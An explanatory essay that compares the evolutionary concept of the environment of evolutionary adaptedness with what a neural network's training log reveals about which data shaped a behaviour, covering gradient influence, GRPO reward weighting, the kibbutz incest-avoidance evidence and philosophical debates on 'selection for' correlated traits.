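# Ancestral environments as statistical composites, and what a training log shows of what a network learned from

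## What is an ancestral environment, and what is a training log?

In evolutionary biology, the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA) is the set of ancestral conditions that shaped a given adaptation, such as the light that shaped the eye or the parasites that shaped the immune system. Biologists have to reconstruct those conditions because nobody recorded them. A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, also owes its behaviour to its past, namely the text, images and tasks that its developers used to train it. Developers can keep a complete record of that material. If they do, do we know what shaped the network?

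People cite training records when they say what a model has learned to pursue. The concept of the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA) gives some reason to hesitate before assuming that those records show what the model learned from, because the two researchers who defined the EEA most carefully denied that one could simply list an ancestral environment.

### A composite, not a place

The term "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" (EEA) goes back to John Bowlby, the psychiatrist known for his work on infant attachment, who used it in 1969. In *The Past Explains the Present*, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1990) defined the EEA as "a statistical composite of the adaptation-relevant properties of the ancestral environments" that members of ancestral populations encountered. Each property is weighted by how often it occurred and how it affected fitness, which is roughly a design's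 expected success in getting its genes into later generations. They wrote that the EEA "is not a place or a habitat, or even a time period", rejecting the view of some critics after Bowlby that it meant a particular habitat, such as the African savannah.

For Tooby and Cosmides, an adaptation is a set of characteristics that reappears generation after generation, and whose genetic basis spread because it dealt with some stable feature of the world better than the rival designs of the time. "Adaptation-relevant" therefore excludes most of the world. An ancestral valley had a soil chemistry, a magnetic field and a view, and most of this made no difference to most of the animals in it. Tooby and Cosmides keep only the properties that "actually interacted with the existing design of the organism". Ultraviolet markings on petals belong in the composite for a bee's colour vision but not for ours,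 so bees and people could have different EEAs even if they had shared a meadow for a million years.

An environment's weight in the composite depends on how much it affected fitness as well as how common it was. Suppose, as an invented example, that a species spends 90% of its generations in forest, where one hazard lowers average fitness by 0.1%, and 10% on open plains, where another lowers it by 5%. Averaged over the whole history, the forest hazard lowers fitness by 0.09% and the plains hazard by 0.5%, so the plains hazard accounts for about 85% of the total loss. In the long run, selection could even favor a heavier build that made the animal look badly designed for the forest, where its ancestors nearly always lived. If that build removed the plains hazard but lowered fitness by 0.5% in every forest generation, five times the forest hazard's effect, the average gain would be 0.5% and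 the average loss 0.45% (0.9 × 0.5%).

Evolutionary psychologists have not always considered both weights. A common argument is that the human mind must fit hunter-gatherer life because our species spent over 99% of its history that way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* replies that the time ancestors spent in one environment is irrelevant if the selection pressures in another were radically different. About 400 generations have passed in the 10,000 years since the end of the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, and strong selection can change a heritable trait a lot in that time. The same reply applies to an argument by Tooby and Cosmides. When the anthropologist Paul Turke asked why the last 500 human generations should matter less than the 500 before them, they answered that the right comparison is with the last 50,000, which are 100 times more important.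 That answer counts generations but leaves out consequences, which are half of their own definition. They have a partial defence, because a complex adaptation needs many genes that each have to spread through the population, so the number of generations limits what selection can build, but the objection still holds for simpler traits.

### Why the eye and language have different EEAs

The forest and plains calculation assumed that plains generations kept recurring. If they had all come early, the many forest generations that followed could have eliminated the heavy build. The order of generations therefore matters, and Tooby and Cosmides concede that if their concept is ambiguous anywhere, it is here. Every lineage goes back several billion years, and it is not obvious which part of that history belongs in the composite.

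Tooby and Cosmides answer that the relevant period depends on the adaptation, and even on the particular change in design. It is the period in which a feature went from one state to another, plus any later period in which selection held it steady. For the human language faculty, the EEA consists of the conditions from its first beginnings until it reached its present structure, and a serious analysis might have to divide that period into steps. The eye evolved over a different period and under different pressures, so its EEA is somewhat different. Strictly speaking, then, there is no single human EEA. Tooby and Cosmides allow the phrase "the human EEA" as shorthand for the most recent period in which the species' whole collection of adaptations took its modern form, and they used "Pleistocene" in that sense. They noted a few minor exceptions, including the ability of adults in herding peoples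 to digest milk.

In a later handbook chapter, *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, Tooby and Cosmides (2015) still call the EEA a statistical composite rather than a particular place or time, but they describe its components slightly differently. The components are now the "enduring selection pressures or cause-and-effect relationships" that pushed the gene variants behind an adaptation upward in frequency until nearly everyone carried them or their frequency settled at a stable balance. This wording no longer mentions weights explicitly, but the substance changes little, since a push on gene frequency already combines how often a condition arose with how much it mattered. The newer wording makes it plainer that an EEA consists of whatever caused the change in gene frequency. The chapter also shows how widely these conditions vary in age. The conditions of natural light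 that shaped the vertebrate eye stayed much the same for hundreds of millions of years, whereas the social and foraging conditions that led human males to provision their children are almost certainly less than two million years old.

### Invariances, and the charge of a "featureless monolith"

Tooby and Cosmides describe an EEA in practice by breaking it into "invariances," statistical regularities that affected fitness and lasted long enough to change a design. Despite the name, the condition itself may have varied. Only its average effect on the design, calculated from the standpoint of one adaptation, has to hold steady.

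Their 1990 examples, whose figures are illustrative, increase in complexity. The simplest is that the temperature was always above freezing. The next gives a mean temperature of 31.2°C and a standard deviation of 8.1. The last concerns kangaroo rats, small desert rodents, and the shrikes that prey on them. Predation is 17.6% more likely under a cloudless full moon than under a new moon, during the first 60 days after the winter solstice, for an animal that ranges as adult males do. Nobody could see this last regularity by looking at a desert, because it is a relation between moonlight, season, behaviour and death. If a naturalist recorded every event of every night for a thousand years, the diary would contain the regularity, but a reader would still have to know to compute it.

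Turke had complained that talk of the EEA turns the past into a "featureless monolith", a simple constant that began to change only with agriculture. The complaint has some force against loose usage, because human ancestors lived in many habitats over a very long time, and saying that people evolved "for the savannah" ignores that variety. Tooby and Cosmides agreed that it would be a mistake to describe humans as adapted to, for instance, the Kalahari desert, but replied that the mistake lies in treating the EEA as a place at all. A composite is a single description that can include as much variation as the facts require. It can include a measure of variability, such as the standard deviation of 8.1, or a rule that applies only on some nights, such as the kangaroo-rat rule.

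The reply works logically, but if an invariance can be a conditional of any complexity, nobody can write out the full composite. Its weights come from fitness consequences, most of which no one ever measured. Critics also object that what we do know about the past is too general. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can safely say that our ancestors had to find mates and feed children, but this is little help in identifying the specific problems a mental mechanism had to solve. Turke also complained that the past can't be observed directly. Tooby and Cosmides answered that the present is full of evidence about it, above all the adaptations themselves.

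### Childhood companions in the kibbutz

Their main worked case is incest avoidance. In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with one another. Tooby and Cosmides's version of the argument starts with why inbreeding is harmful, which is because children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a damaging gene. Ancestral foragers lived in groups where mating between relatives was a real possibility. Nobody can see relatedness, so a mechanism for avoiding relatives had to use a cue, a property of its input that it could use to choose its output. Closeness in infancy and childhood was a good cue because the children who grew up beside you were mostly your kin.

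The kibbutzim, Israel's collective farms, changed this environment. Children of different families grew up together from birth in small groups of the same age and slept in a communal children's house. The anthropologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 married couples from 211 kibbutzim. Only 14 couples came from the same peer group, and none of these had been together for the whole of their first six years. Tooby and Cosmides treat the kibbutz as an environmental "mutation", a change in an invariance on which the mechanism relied. The mechanism still responded to being raised together, even though this no longer indicated kinship. On this view, whether avoiding crèche-mates helps or harms reproduction today has no bearing on why people do it.

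Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides gathered more direct evidence about the cues for *The architecture of human kin detection* (2007), questioning over 600 people about their siblings. They expected two cues to matter. The first is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the newborn is a sibling but is available only to the older child. The second is the number of years that two children live in the same home. As expected, among people who had not seen their mother with the sibling as a newborn, longer co-residence went with more help given to that sibling, more disgust at the thought of sex with them and firmer moral condemnation of incest between siblings in general. Among people who had seen it, years of co-residence predicted none of these. Co-residence predicted most of the responses better than people's beliefs about their relatedness did, and it still predicted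 them when people believed the sibling was adopted or a step-sibling. The data are correlational, as Lieberman and her colleagues acknowledge, so some unmeasured factor that closely tracks the two cues could explain the results.

They also argue that the cues must come from the ancestral past. A child could not learn from experience which signs of kinship are reliable in the local environment, because checking a sign requires already knowing who is kin, which is the problem the mechanism has to solve.

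The kibbutz evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, pointed out that marriage is a poor measure of attraction, especially for people who left for the army after school and met many other potential partners there. They interviewed 60 people who had grown up in the communal system and found that attraction to peers was common. Only two described moderate or strong sexual aversion. Several older studies had also reported that kibbutz educators disapproved of romance within the group, which would explain the small number of marriages without any evolved mechanism. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, adds that a re-analysis of Shepher's figures found the marriage rate close to that expected by chance, given the other partners available.

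Shor takes a side in this dispute, and he admits that his interviews did not compare attraction to peers with attraction to outsiders. Lieberman helped conduct a later survey of 49 kibbutz-raised adults, but its results were mixed. Men reported less attraction to the women they had lived beside longest, while women reported more attraction to the men they had lived beside longest. The better evidence may come from Taiwan, where some families adopted a small girl and raised her as their son's future bride. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared over 14,000 marriages. Couples who first met on their wedding day had 25% more children than couples raised together, whose divorce rate was 2.5 times as high. The families wanted these marriages, so a rule against them cannot explain the result, but the marriages' low status and the harsh treatment of adopted girls might. Shor accepts that the Taiwanese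 figures suggest some reduction in attraction, but denies that they show aversion.

Growing up together probably dampens attraction somewhat, but the strong version of Westermarck's claim seems to go beyond the evidence. The case is still a useful model because its structure does not depend on the size of the effect. A mechanism can respond to a proxy for what mattered, work well as long as the two occur together, and misfire when they no longer do.

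### What happens in training, and what a log of it holds

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers using examples, each of which pairs an input with a target. The input might be a photograph and the target the label "wolf". For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the target is the next word (strictly, the next word fragment). The network produces an output, and a formula called the loss turns the gap between output and target into a single number. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next word. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

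Calculus then tells the training program how the loss would change if each parameter moved a little. This list of slopes is the gradient, and a gradient step moves every parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. A very simple network might have one parameter, w, that multiplies its input. If w starts at 1 and the training example has input 2 and target 6, the output is 2, which is 4 too low. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 16, and its slope with respect to w is −16. With a learning rate of 0.01, w rises from 1 to 1.16, the output rises to 2.32 and the loss falls to about 13.5. Many more such steps bring w close to 3. If w had already been 3, the slope would have been zero and the example would have changed nothing. An example's effect therefore depends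 on the state of the network when it arrives, so the same document can matter a great deal early in training and hardly at all later. Real training averages the gradient over a batch of examples and may take hundreds of thousands of steps.

Language models usually go through a further stage called reinforcement learning, in which they learn from scores on their own attempts at a task instead of from supplied answers. The model makes several attempts, and a person, a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward. The update then makes attempts that scored above average more probable and the rest less probable. For example, if a model tries a mathematics problem four times and gets a reward of 1 for its one correct answer and 0 for the others, the average is 0.25. The update weights the successful attempt by +0.75 and each failure by −0.25. The weight applies to the whole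 attempt, including any steps that had nothing to do with the success. The model itself writes the text that shapes it at this stage, so a list of the documents that the developers collected would not include that text.

Here, a training log covers both stages. It contains the data in the order the network received them, the starting values of the parameters, the settings (learning rate, batch size and so on) and, for reinforcement learning, every task, attempt and reward. With this log and the same software and hardware, an engineer could in principle repeat the training and get nearly the same network. Biologists have no comparable record. Such a log corresponds to a film of every ancestor's life, whereas the EEA is a summary of the parts of those lives that changed the organism's design, weighted by their effect. The log doesn't provide a similar summary for the network, because it doesn't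 record how much each part of training changed it.

The gap is clearest when a network has learned a shortcut, a cue that works on the training data but fails when conditions change. In a well-known 2016 demonstration, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, deliberately chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. It labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, and a wolf on bare ground as a husky. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 of the students said they would trust it. After the students also saw which parts of each picture the classifier had relied on, only 3 still did.

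## What would the matching composite be for a neural network?

The wolf-and-husky classifier learned from only 20 photographs, but even seeing all of them wouldn't tell us how much each one contributed to the classifier's reliance on snow. For that we would need a weight for each photograph. Following the 1990 definition, we could combine how often the photograph came up in training with its effect each time. Someone with the training log could in principle calculate both for a network, which isn't possible for a species.

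### What one training step does to one behaviour

Start by choosing a behaviour and expressing it as a number, φ (phi). For the classifier, φ might be the score it gives to "wolf" for a particular photograph of a husky in snow. This number depends on the network's parameters, written together as θ (theta), and ∇φ(θ) is the list of slopes showing how φ would change if each parameter rose a little. A training example z has a similar list, ∇L(z, θ), which contains the slopes of its loss. Plain gradient descent moves the parameters against the loss slopes of the examples in the batch, so for a small step φ changes by about

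Δφ ≈ −η Σ ∇φ(θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

The sum runs over the examples in the batch, and η (eta) is the learning rate divided by the batch size. The dot stands for an inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

Suppose a network has two parameters, and the slopes of φ are 1 and 2. An example whose loss slopes are −3 and 1 gives an inner product of (1 × −3) + (2 × 1) = −1, so with a learning rate of 0.01 it raises φ by 0.01. An example with loss slopes of −2 and 1 gives an inner product of zero. It raises one parameter by 0.02 and lowers the other by 0.01, but their effects on φ cancel. The same example might matter a great deal for some other behaviour.

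For language models, the inner product splits into factors that are easier to interpret. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula by Ren and Sutherland in which φ is the log-probability of an answer to one prompt and the training example is a different prompt. One factor measures how wrong the model currently is about the training example. Another measures how much the two prompts depend on the same parameters, so that a change made for one also affects the other. The remaining factor only converts raw scores into log-probabilities. An example therefore changes φ little if the model already gets it right or if the two prompts depend on mostly different parameters.

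The formula is an approximation, with an error that grows with the square of the learning rate. Its factors also change during training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) notes that the similarity between two prompts depends on the current weights, although it barely changes in very wide networks with small learning rates. In an experiment on handwritten digits, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found that the similarity was fairly stable, while the error factor changed gradually. Where the similarity is stable, an example loses influence mainly because the network has learned it.

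Researchers can also measure the effect of a training step directly, without the formula. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports "tail-patch" scores, which measure how the probability of a target text changes after an extra training step on chosen examples.

### Adding up the run

An example's share in a behaviour is the total of its effects over every step t in which it appeared:

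share(z) = −Σ η ∇φ(θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ)

The shares of all the examples add up to roughly the whole change in φ over training. The effective training distribution for φ is the training data with each example weighted by its share. This is a working definition, because the term has no settled one in machine learning.

A share differs from the weights that developers assign because it depends on what the network did with the data it got. The assigned weights are decisions about what to feed the network, and the log contains them. *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling* (2025) points out that the usual loss gives every token, or word fragment, a weight of 1. Developers can depart from this by selecting, reweighting or reordering data, and *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) treats all of these as policies that change the current training distribution.

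Shares can be negative because some examples push φ down. To express them as percentages, one can divide the absolute value of each share by the sum of the absolute values and note the direction separately.

The parts of the definition by Tooby and Cosmides line up with the formula as follows.

| Environment of evolutionary adaptedness | Effective training distribution |
|---|---|
| How often a condition occurred | How many times an example came up in training |
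| How the condition affected fitness | The inner product: how far one appearance moved φ |
| Only properties that interacted with the existing design count | The inner product depends on the weights θ at that moment |
| Each adaptation has its own EEA | Each behaviour φ has its own list of shares |

The 1990 definition and the formula measure consequences slightly differently. The definition uses fitness, whereas the formula uses the change in φ, which is closer to a change in the design itself. The 2015 wording, which uses gene frequencies, fits the formula better.

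A share also describes only what happened in one particular run, so it doesn't show what would have happened without the example. In the one-parameter network from earlier, w starts at 1 and should reach 3. If the learning rate is raised to 0.1 and the network is trained on two identical examples, one after the other, the first moves w from 1 to 2.6 and the second moves it to 2.92, so their shares are 83% and 17%. Without the first example, the second would move w from 1 to 2.6. Removing the example with the 83% share therefore reduces the total change in w by only 0.32, or 17% of the original 1.92. Finding out how sensitive the final model is to an example's weight requires following the effect of a change through every later step, which *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes as differentiating through the whole training trajectory.

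### A hundred copies against two

Next-token prediction is simple enough that we can work out some weights by hand. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the model gave probability p to the token that comes next, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's logit is p − 1. A step of gradient descent therefore raises that logit in proportion to 1 − p. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the same one-token case as the simplest setting for its theory.

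A token that the model already predicts at 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, and a token predicted at 0.5 gets a push of 0.5. If the predictions don't change, 100 copies of the first token give the same total push as 2 copies of the second. The first token would then make up 98% of those 102 log entries but supply half of the push.

Counts are a much better guide at the start of training. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each one a probability of about 1 in 50,000, so 1 − p is close to 1 for every token, and 100 copies of a token push about 50 times as hard as 2 copies. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) derives that, early in training, the size of a token's gradient in the output layer rises with its frequency. *Memory-Efficient LLM Pretraining via Minimalist Optimizer Design* (2025) reports that, in practice, certain very frequent tokens had much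 larger output-layer gradients than the rest, which made training unstable unless the researchers rescaled the gradients.

Some text stays unpredictable however long training lasts. Suppose that "heads" follows a certain phrase half the time and "tails" follows it otherwise, and that the model has correctly learned to give each a probability of 0.5. Every "heads" pushes the logit for "heads" up by 0.5, and every "tails" pushes it down by 0.5. Over thousands of such lines, these large pushes nearly cancel. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap* splits the gradient into a component from the mismatch between model and data and a component from the randomness of the data. The random component tends to cancel within a large batch, which fits the paper's finding that late in training a token's gradient shrinks as the batch grows. Ranking training examples by the size of their gradients would put the "heads"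 and "tails" lines near the top, even though the model was no longer learning anything from them.

The inner product avoids that mistake because it accounts for direction. *VCORE* (2025) uses an inner product this way for models that learn from worked chains of reasoning. It scores each token by how well its gradient lines up with the overall direction that lowers the loss, and gives more weight to tokens that score well. In effect, φ is the loss on the whole solution.

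All of this assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with the optimiser Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a measure of its recent size, so parameters whose gradients are usually small, such as those for rare tokens, take larger steps than the formula gives them. Each batch also continues to affect later steps through the averages. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* distinguishes between data policies, which change which data the model learns from, and Adam, which transforms the resulting gradients. Both affect the shares, so two runs could use the same documents in the same order and still have different effective training distributions if their optimisers differed.

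### Fifty problems out of 2,050

In reinforcement learning the weights can be far more uneven. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, weights each attempt by how its reward compares with its group's average, as in the earlier four-attempt example. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and the log of one pass through the data lists 1,000 problems that the model always solves, 1,000 that it never solves and 50 that it solves in 4 of 8 attempts.

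The log lists 2,050 problems and 16,400 attempts. Each attempt's weight is its score (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) minus the average score on that problem. On the 2,000 problems that the model either always or never solves, every attempt equals the average and gets a weight of zero. On the other 50, the model succeeds half the time, so each correct attempt gets +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. Only these 50 problems (2.4%) and their 400 attempts change the model.

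This holds for the part of training that comes from rewards. Some versions, including the one in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025), add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and that penalty can affect training on any problem.

Problems between the extremes have unequal weights too. A problem with success rate p has a weight proportional to p(1 − p), according to *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026). That gives 0.25 for a problem solved in 4 of 8 attempts and about 0.11 for one solved in 1 of 8, so the harder problem counts less than half as much. Many developers also divide each weight by the group's standard deviation. The harder problem then counts about two-thirds as much as the easier one, and its single correct attempt gets a weight of 2.6 instead of 0.9. The log would record that choice in one line of its settings.

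Recent measurements suggest that the example is exaggerated but not absurd. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to use software tools. Only about 20% of the problems gave any learning signal, even though for one of the models they had already removed problems that were too easy or too hard. *Max Out GRPO Signal* found that ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a set of hard reasoning problems within 16 attempts. Most of the rest were in the "dead zone", the paper's term for problems where no attempt succeeds and the model learns nothing. Supplying the opening of a correct solution made a substantial fraction of those problems learnable.

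*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from different stages of training and found that those that failed every attempt on a larger share of problems performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. This is weak evidence that such problems hold a model back, since a worse model would fail more problems anyway. *Online Difficulty Filtering* is more persuasive because the researchers changed the training data. They kept problems of intermediate difficulty, and their model outperformed ordinary GRPO with fewer than half as many updates.

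A problem's weight also changes as the model learns. Liu and colleagues found that problems moved in and out of the useful group during training, so filtering them beforehand was unreliable. This is a measurable form of the dependence on "existing design". A model may learn nothing from a problem in the first week but a lot in the second, once it starts to solve the problem occasionally.

Problems that the model always solves are harder to classify. An adaptation's EEA includes any later period in which selection held it steady, and an always-solved problem could hold a network's behaviour steady in the same way. If the model began to fail the problem, the failed attempts would get negative weights and training would correct the lapse. Such lapses do seem to happen. When Liu and colleagues' models solved a problem in every attempt during one pass, the probability that they did so again in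 the next was, over most of training, above 0.8 for simple requests and above 0.9 for longer conversations. Up to a fifth of the simple ones may therefore have started to affect training again. If no lapse occurs, though, the problem's share is exactly zero, so the formula leaves it out even though it could have corrected one.

The 50 problems also have a weakness, because each weight applies to every token of an attempt. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) compared these uniform weights with estimates of how much each token contributed to success. The two reliably agreed in sign only when all 8 attempts succeeded or all 8 failed, and those cases gave the model nothing to learn. Agreement was worst when about 4 of the 8 succeeded, so the method is worst at crediting the right steps on the problems that change the model most.

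### How far the comparison with evolution holds

Natural selection and gradient descent get their information in different ways. An animal survives or dies as a whole, so a gene for sharper eyesight can disappear because its carrier had bad teeth, whereas a gradient contains a separate slope for every parameter. This difference is smaller when fitness is assigned, as Tooby and Cosmides do, to inherited designs as an expected outcome rather than to individual animals. Over many bodies, the bad teeth average out and leave the gene's typical effect, which plays much the same role as a slope. But such averages are noisy, and *drift-diffusion threshold*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how noise limits selection's ability to resolve small differences in fitness. Selection also can only act on a useful variant once it has arisen, while gradient descent can adjust every parameter at once,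 even if nothing like the improved network has ever existed.

The weighting by frequency and consequence still applies despite this objection, since in both processes many small effects add up to a design. The "existing design" must be defined more broadly for a network, which can respond to an example without a lucky mutation. Reinforcement learning is closer to the biological case because it rewards whole attempts and cannot reinforce a solution that the model never produces, just as selection cannot favour a trait that no animal has.

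Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a more basic objection. Pope argues that evolution works on two levels. Selection adjusts the genome once per generation, and in between, each animal's brain learns until death wipes out most of what it learned. At two updates a second for 20 years, a human brain would make about 1.2 billion updates for every one that evolution makes. Developers, by contrast, update one network directly over a single long run, which is more like an animal's learning within its lifetime. Pope adds that ancestral and modern people are separate "training runs", because each person learns afresh from their own surroundings, so a modern person who behaves unlike an ancestor is not an example of one trained system meeting new conditions.

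Some experimental evidence supports keeping the levels apart. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* describes networks whose starting weights evolved according to how well each network performed after a period of learning. These networks learned very differently from networks trained by gradient descent alone or by an evolutionary algorithm alone.

Tooby and Cosmides similarly distinguish the EEA, which explains why an organism has its inherited programs, from the "ontogenetic environment", the conditions in which an individual grows up and which those programs take as input. On Pope's account, a training log would be a record of the second. The formula applies whichever environment the log records, because it has no terms for genes or generations and needs only a process that changes a system in small steps. But Pope's objection does weaken the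 case for predicting how AI systems will behave from how humans turned out.

The kibbutz may be an exception. If Lieberman and her colleagues are right that a child cannot learn from experience which signs of kinship to trust, then growing up in a children's house did not retrain that part of the mind. Its cues would have been fixed beforehand, much as a released model's weights are fixed before it is used. Most human behaviour involves far more learning than this, and Pope's point seems right for most of it.

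Pope's argument leaves open whether anything in AI development resembles natural selection. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, also treats a training run as development, and says that selection happens among whole models. Developers copy some models, fine-tune them or use them to train successors, and abandon others. Dalla Riva calls the prediction tasks in the training data the "token ecology", and the benchmarks, uses and preferences that determine a model's future the "evaluation ecology". The two can favour different things. Whether a proof is valid may barely affect which word comes next, but it matters a lot to people choosing a model for mathematics.

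A training log leaves out selection between runs. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that test users like best. The released version's log contains nothing about the other nine, yet the choice among them partly explains why the public has a model with those habits. A full account of what shaped the model would need a second list for this selection. It is less clear how closely such choices follow evolutionary theory. Dalla Riva's results require, among other things, that models inherit traits from their predecessors and that the standards of success stay roughly constant. He considers this more plausible for the tiny transformers in his experiments than for the commercial market.

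Dalla Riva's mathematics suggests another way to build the composite. Suppose the world can be in either of two equally likely states, and a model fails to tell them apart. In 999 contexts out of 1,000 this makes no difference to the next token, but in the remaining one the first state always leads to "yes" and the second always to "no". The best the model can do there is to give each word a probability of 0.5, which produces a loss of 0.69. Averaged over all the contexts, the confusion adds about 0.0007 to the loss. This is again frequency times consequence, but calculated for an ideal predictor, and it does not depend on the order of the data, the optimiser or the network's current weights. Dalla Riva states that the theorem concerns the target of training and does not describe how real training proceeds. It shows which distinctions help to predict the data. Shares are the closer match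 because they measure how the data changed one particular network, and Tooby and Cosmides's condition concerns the existing design.

The remaining objection is that fitness may not be a target at all. Comparisons between AI and evolution often treat it as evolution's target, and then ask whether a network will miss its own target in the same way. Suppose a pigeon breeder likes short beaks, and short-beaked birds leave three chicks each while the others leave one. The figures 3 and 1 measure how strongly the breeder favours short beaks, but it would be odd to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. *Concepts of Fitness and Selection* (2013) examines four definitions of fitness and argues that under each of them fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, which is why one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning it. Tooby and Cosmides warn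 against a related mistake, the belief that organisms must be striving for fitness because evolution tends to increase it.

The loss resembles a target more than fitness does, since developers write it down and the training program calculates slopes from it. But the formula uses the loss only for those slopes. If an example has a 40% share in some behaviour, it supplied 40% of the training influence that produced that behaviour in that run. This share doesn't show whether the network pursues a low loss, a high reward or anything else, so an argument from training data to a model's goals needs a further step.

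One remaining difference from the biological definition is that Tooby and Cosmides's composite consists of properties of the environment, such as moonlight or the presence of a childhood companion, while a share belongs to a whole example. A photograph of a wolf in snow has a single share in the classifier's answer, which the formula does not divide between the wolf and the snow.

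## When two cues go together, which one was selected for?

The problem of the wolf and the snow also arises in evolution, when two traits always occur in the same animals. Philosophers of biology disagree about whether natural selection can then favour one trait and not the other, and their dispute helps show how much anyone can learn from a training log.

### A toy that sorts balls by size

In his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* something from selection *for* it, using a child's toy as his example. The toy contains a stack of discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. The large balls inside are all red, the medium ones yellow and the small ones green. If you shake the toy, the small green balls end up at the bottom.

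The toy has selected the small balls, which are also the green balls, but it has selected *for* smallness only, because size determined which balls fell through. A small red ball would have fallen through too if there had been one. For living things, Sober (2010) repeats his original definition in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*: there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having that trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully in that population.

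The standard biological example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. If animals with hearts replace animals without them, both pumping and thumping become universal, but only pumping was selected for.

### Fodor's frog

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought natural selection could not support this distinction. In *Against Darwinism*, he describes a frog that snaps at flies. Suppose that all the small black things flying around its pond are flies. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black things will then catch the same meals. If we say that selection favoured the frogs for snapping at flies, we are also saying that it would not have favoured them if the black things had mostly been airgun pellets. That is a claim about ponds that never existed, and Fodor asked what could make such a claim true.

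A breeder's intentions could settle which of two linked traits was selected for. Fodor imagines a grandmother who grows zinnias for market. The plants that sell best may also have the most elaborate roots, but she selects for price and could tell you so. Natural selection has no mind and therefore no intentions. In *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, an essay in the London Review of Books, Fodor asked whether selection favoured polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings, and answered "Search me".

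Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini expanded the argument in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). In Sober's reconstruction, when two traits always occur together, selection for only one of them requires certain claims to be true about what would have happened if the traits had separated. These claims could be true only if natural selection had intentions or if there were laws about which traits it favours. Natural selection has no intentions, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argue that there are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on the creature and its surroundings. They conclude that when two traits always occur together, there is never selection for one but not the other.

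### What the replies settle

Sober accepts that natural selection is mindless but rejects the argument about laws. There is a law of gravity even though the gravitational force on the Earth depends on the mass of the sun, the moon and everything else. Evolutionary biology also has general statements that cover cases that never happened. For example, Ronald Fisher's model of sex ratios implies that when males outnumber females, selection favors producing daughters, provided that mating is random and sons and daughters take equal resources to raise. Some philosophers would not call this a law because it is mathematics that no observation could refute. Sober replies that biology has plenty of laws unless laws must be open to refutation, in which case claims about selection do not need laws to support them.

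His more important reply is that "selection for" is about causes, and scientists have ways of separating causes that occur together. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini agree that you can find out whether whisky or ice makes a drinker tipsy by serving each without the other. Biologists do the same with animals. If two genes always occur together in a wild population, they can disable one, then the other, then both, and compare how well the animals do. In principle, someone could also muffle the sound of a heart without stopping it from pumping.

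In their 2010 review of *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Ned Block and Philip Kitcher took Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini to deny that there is any fact of the matter about which of two correlated traits causes an animal to leave more offspring. They and several other reviewers objected that this would stop every science from telling causes from correlations. In an update for the paperback edition, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call the view "preposterous" and deny ever holding it. They say that there is a fact of the matter and that experiments can find it. But they argue that natural selection can't run experiments and responds only to the correlation between a trait and reproductive success, which is the same for both traits.

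Sober thinks the book is less consistent than this. According to one page, the toy's effect on the balls does not depend on their colour, but according to the next, one might equally describe the toy as sorting by colour. He also denies that natural selection has to do anything more to "distinguish" the traits. If pumping blood caused animals to leave more offspring, there was by definition selection for pumping blood.

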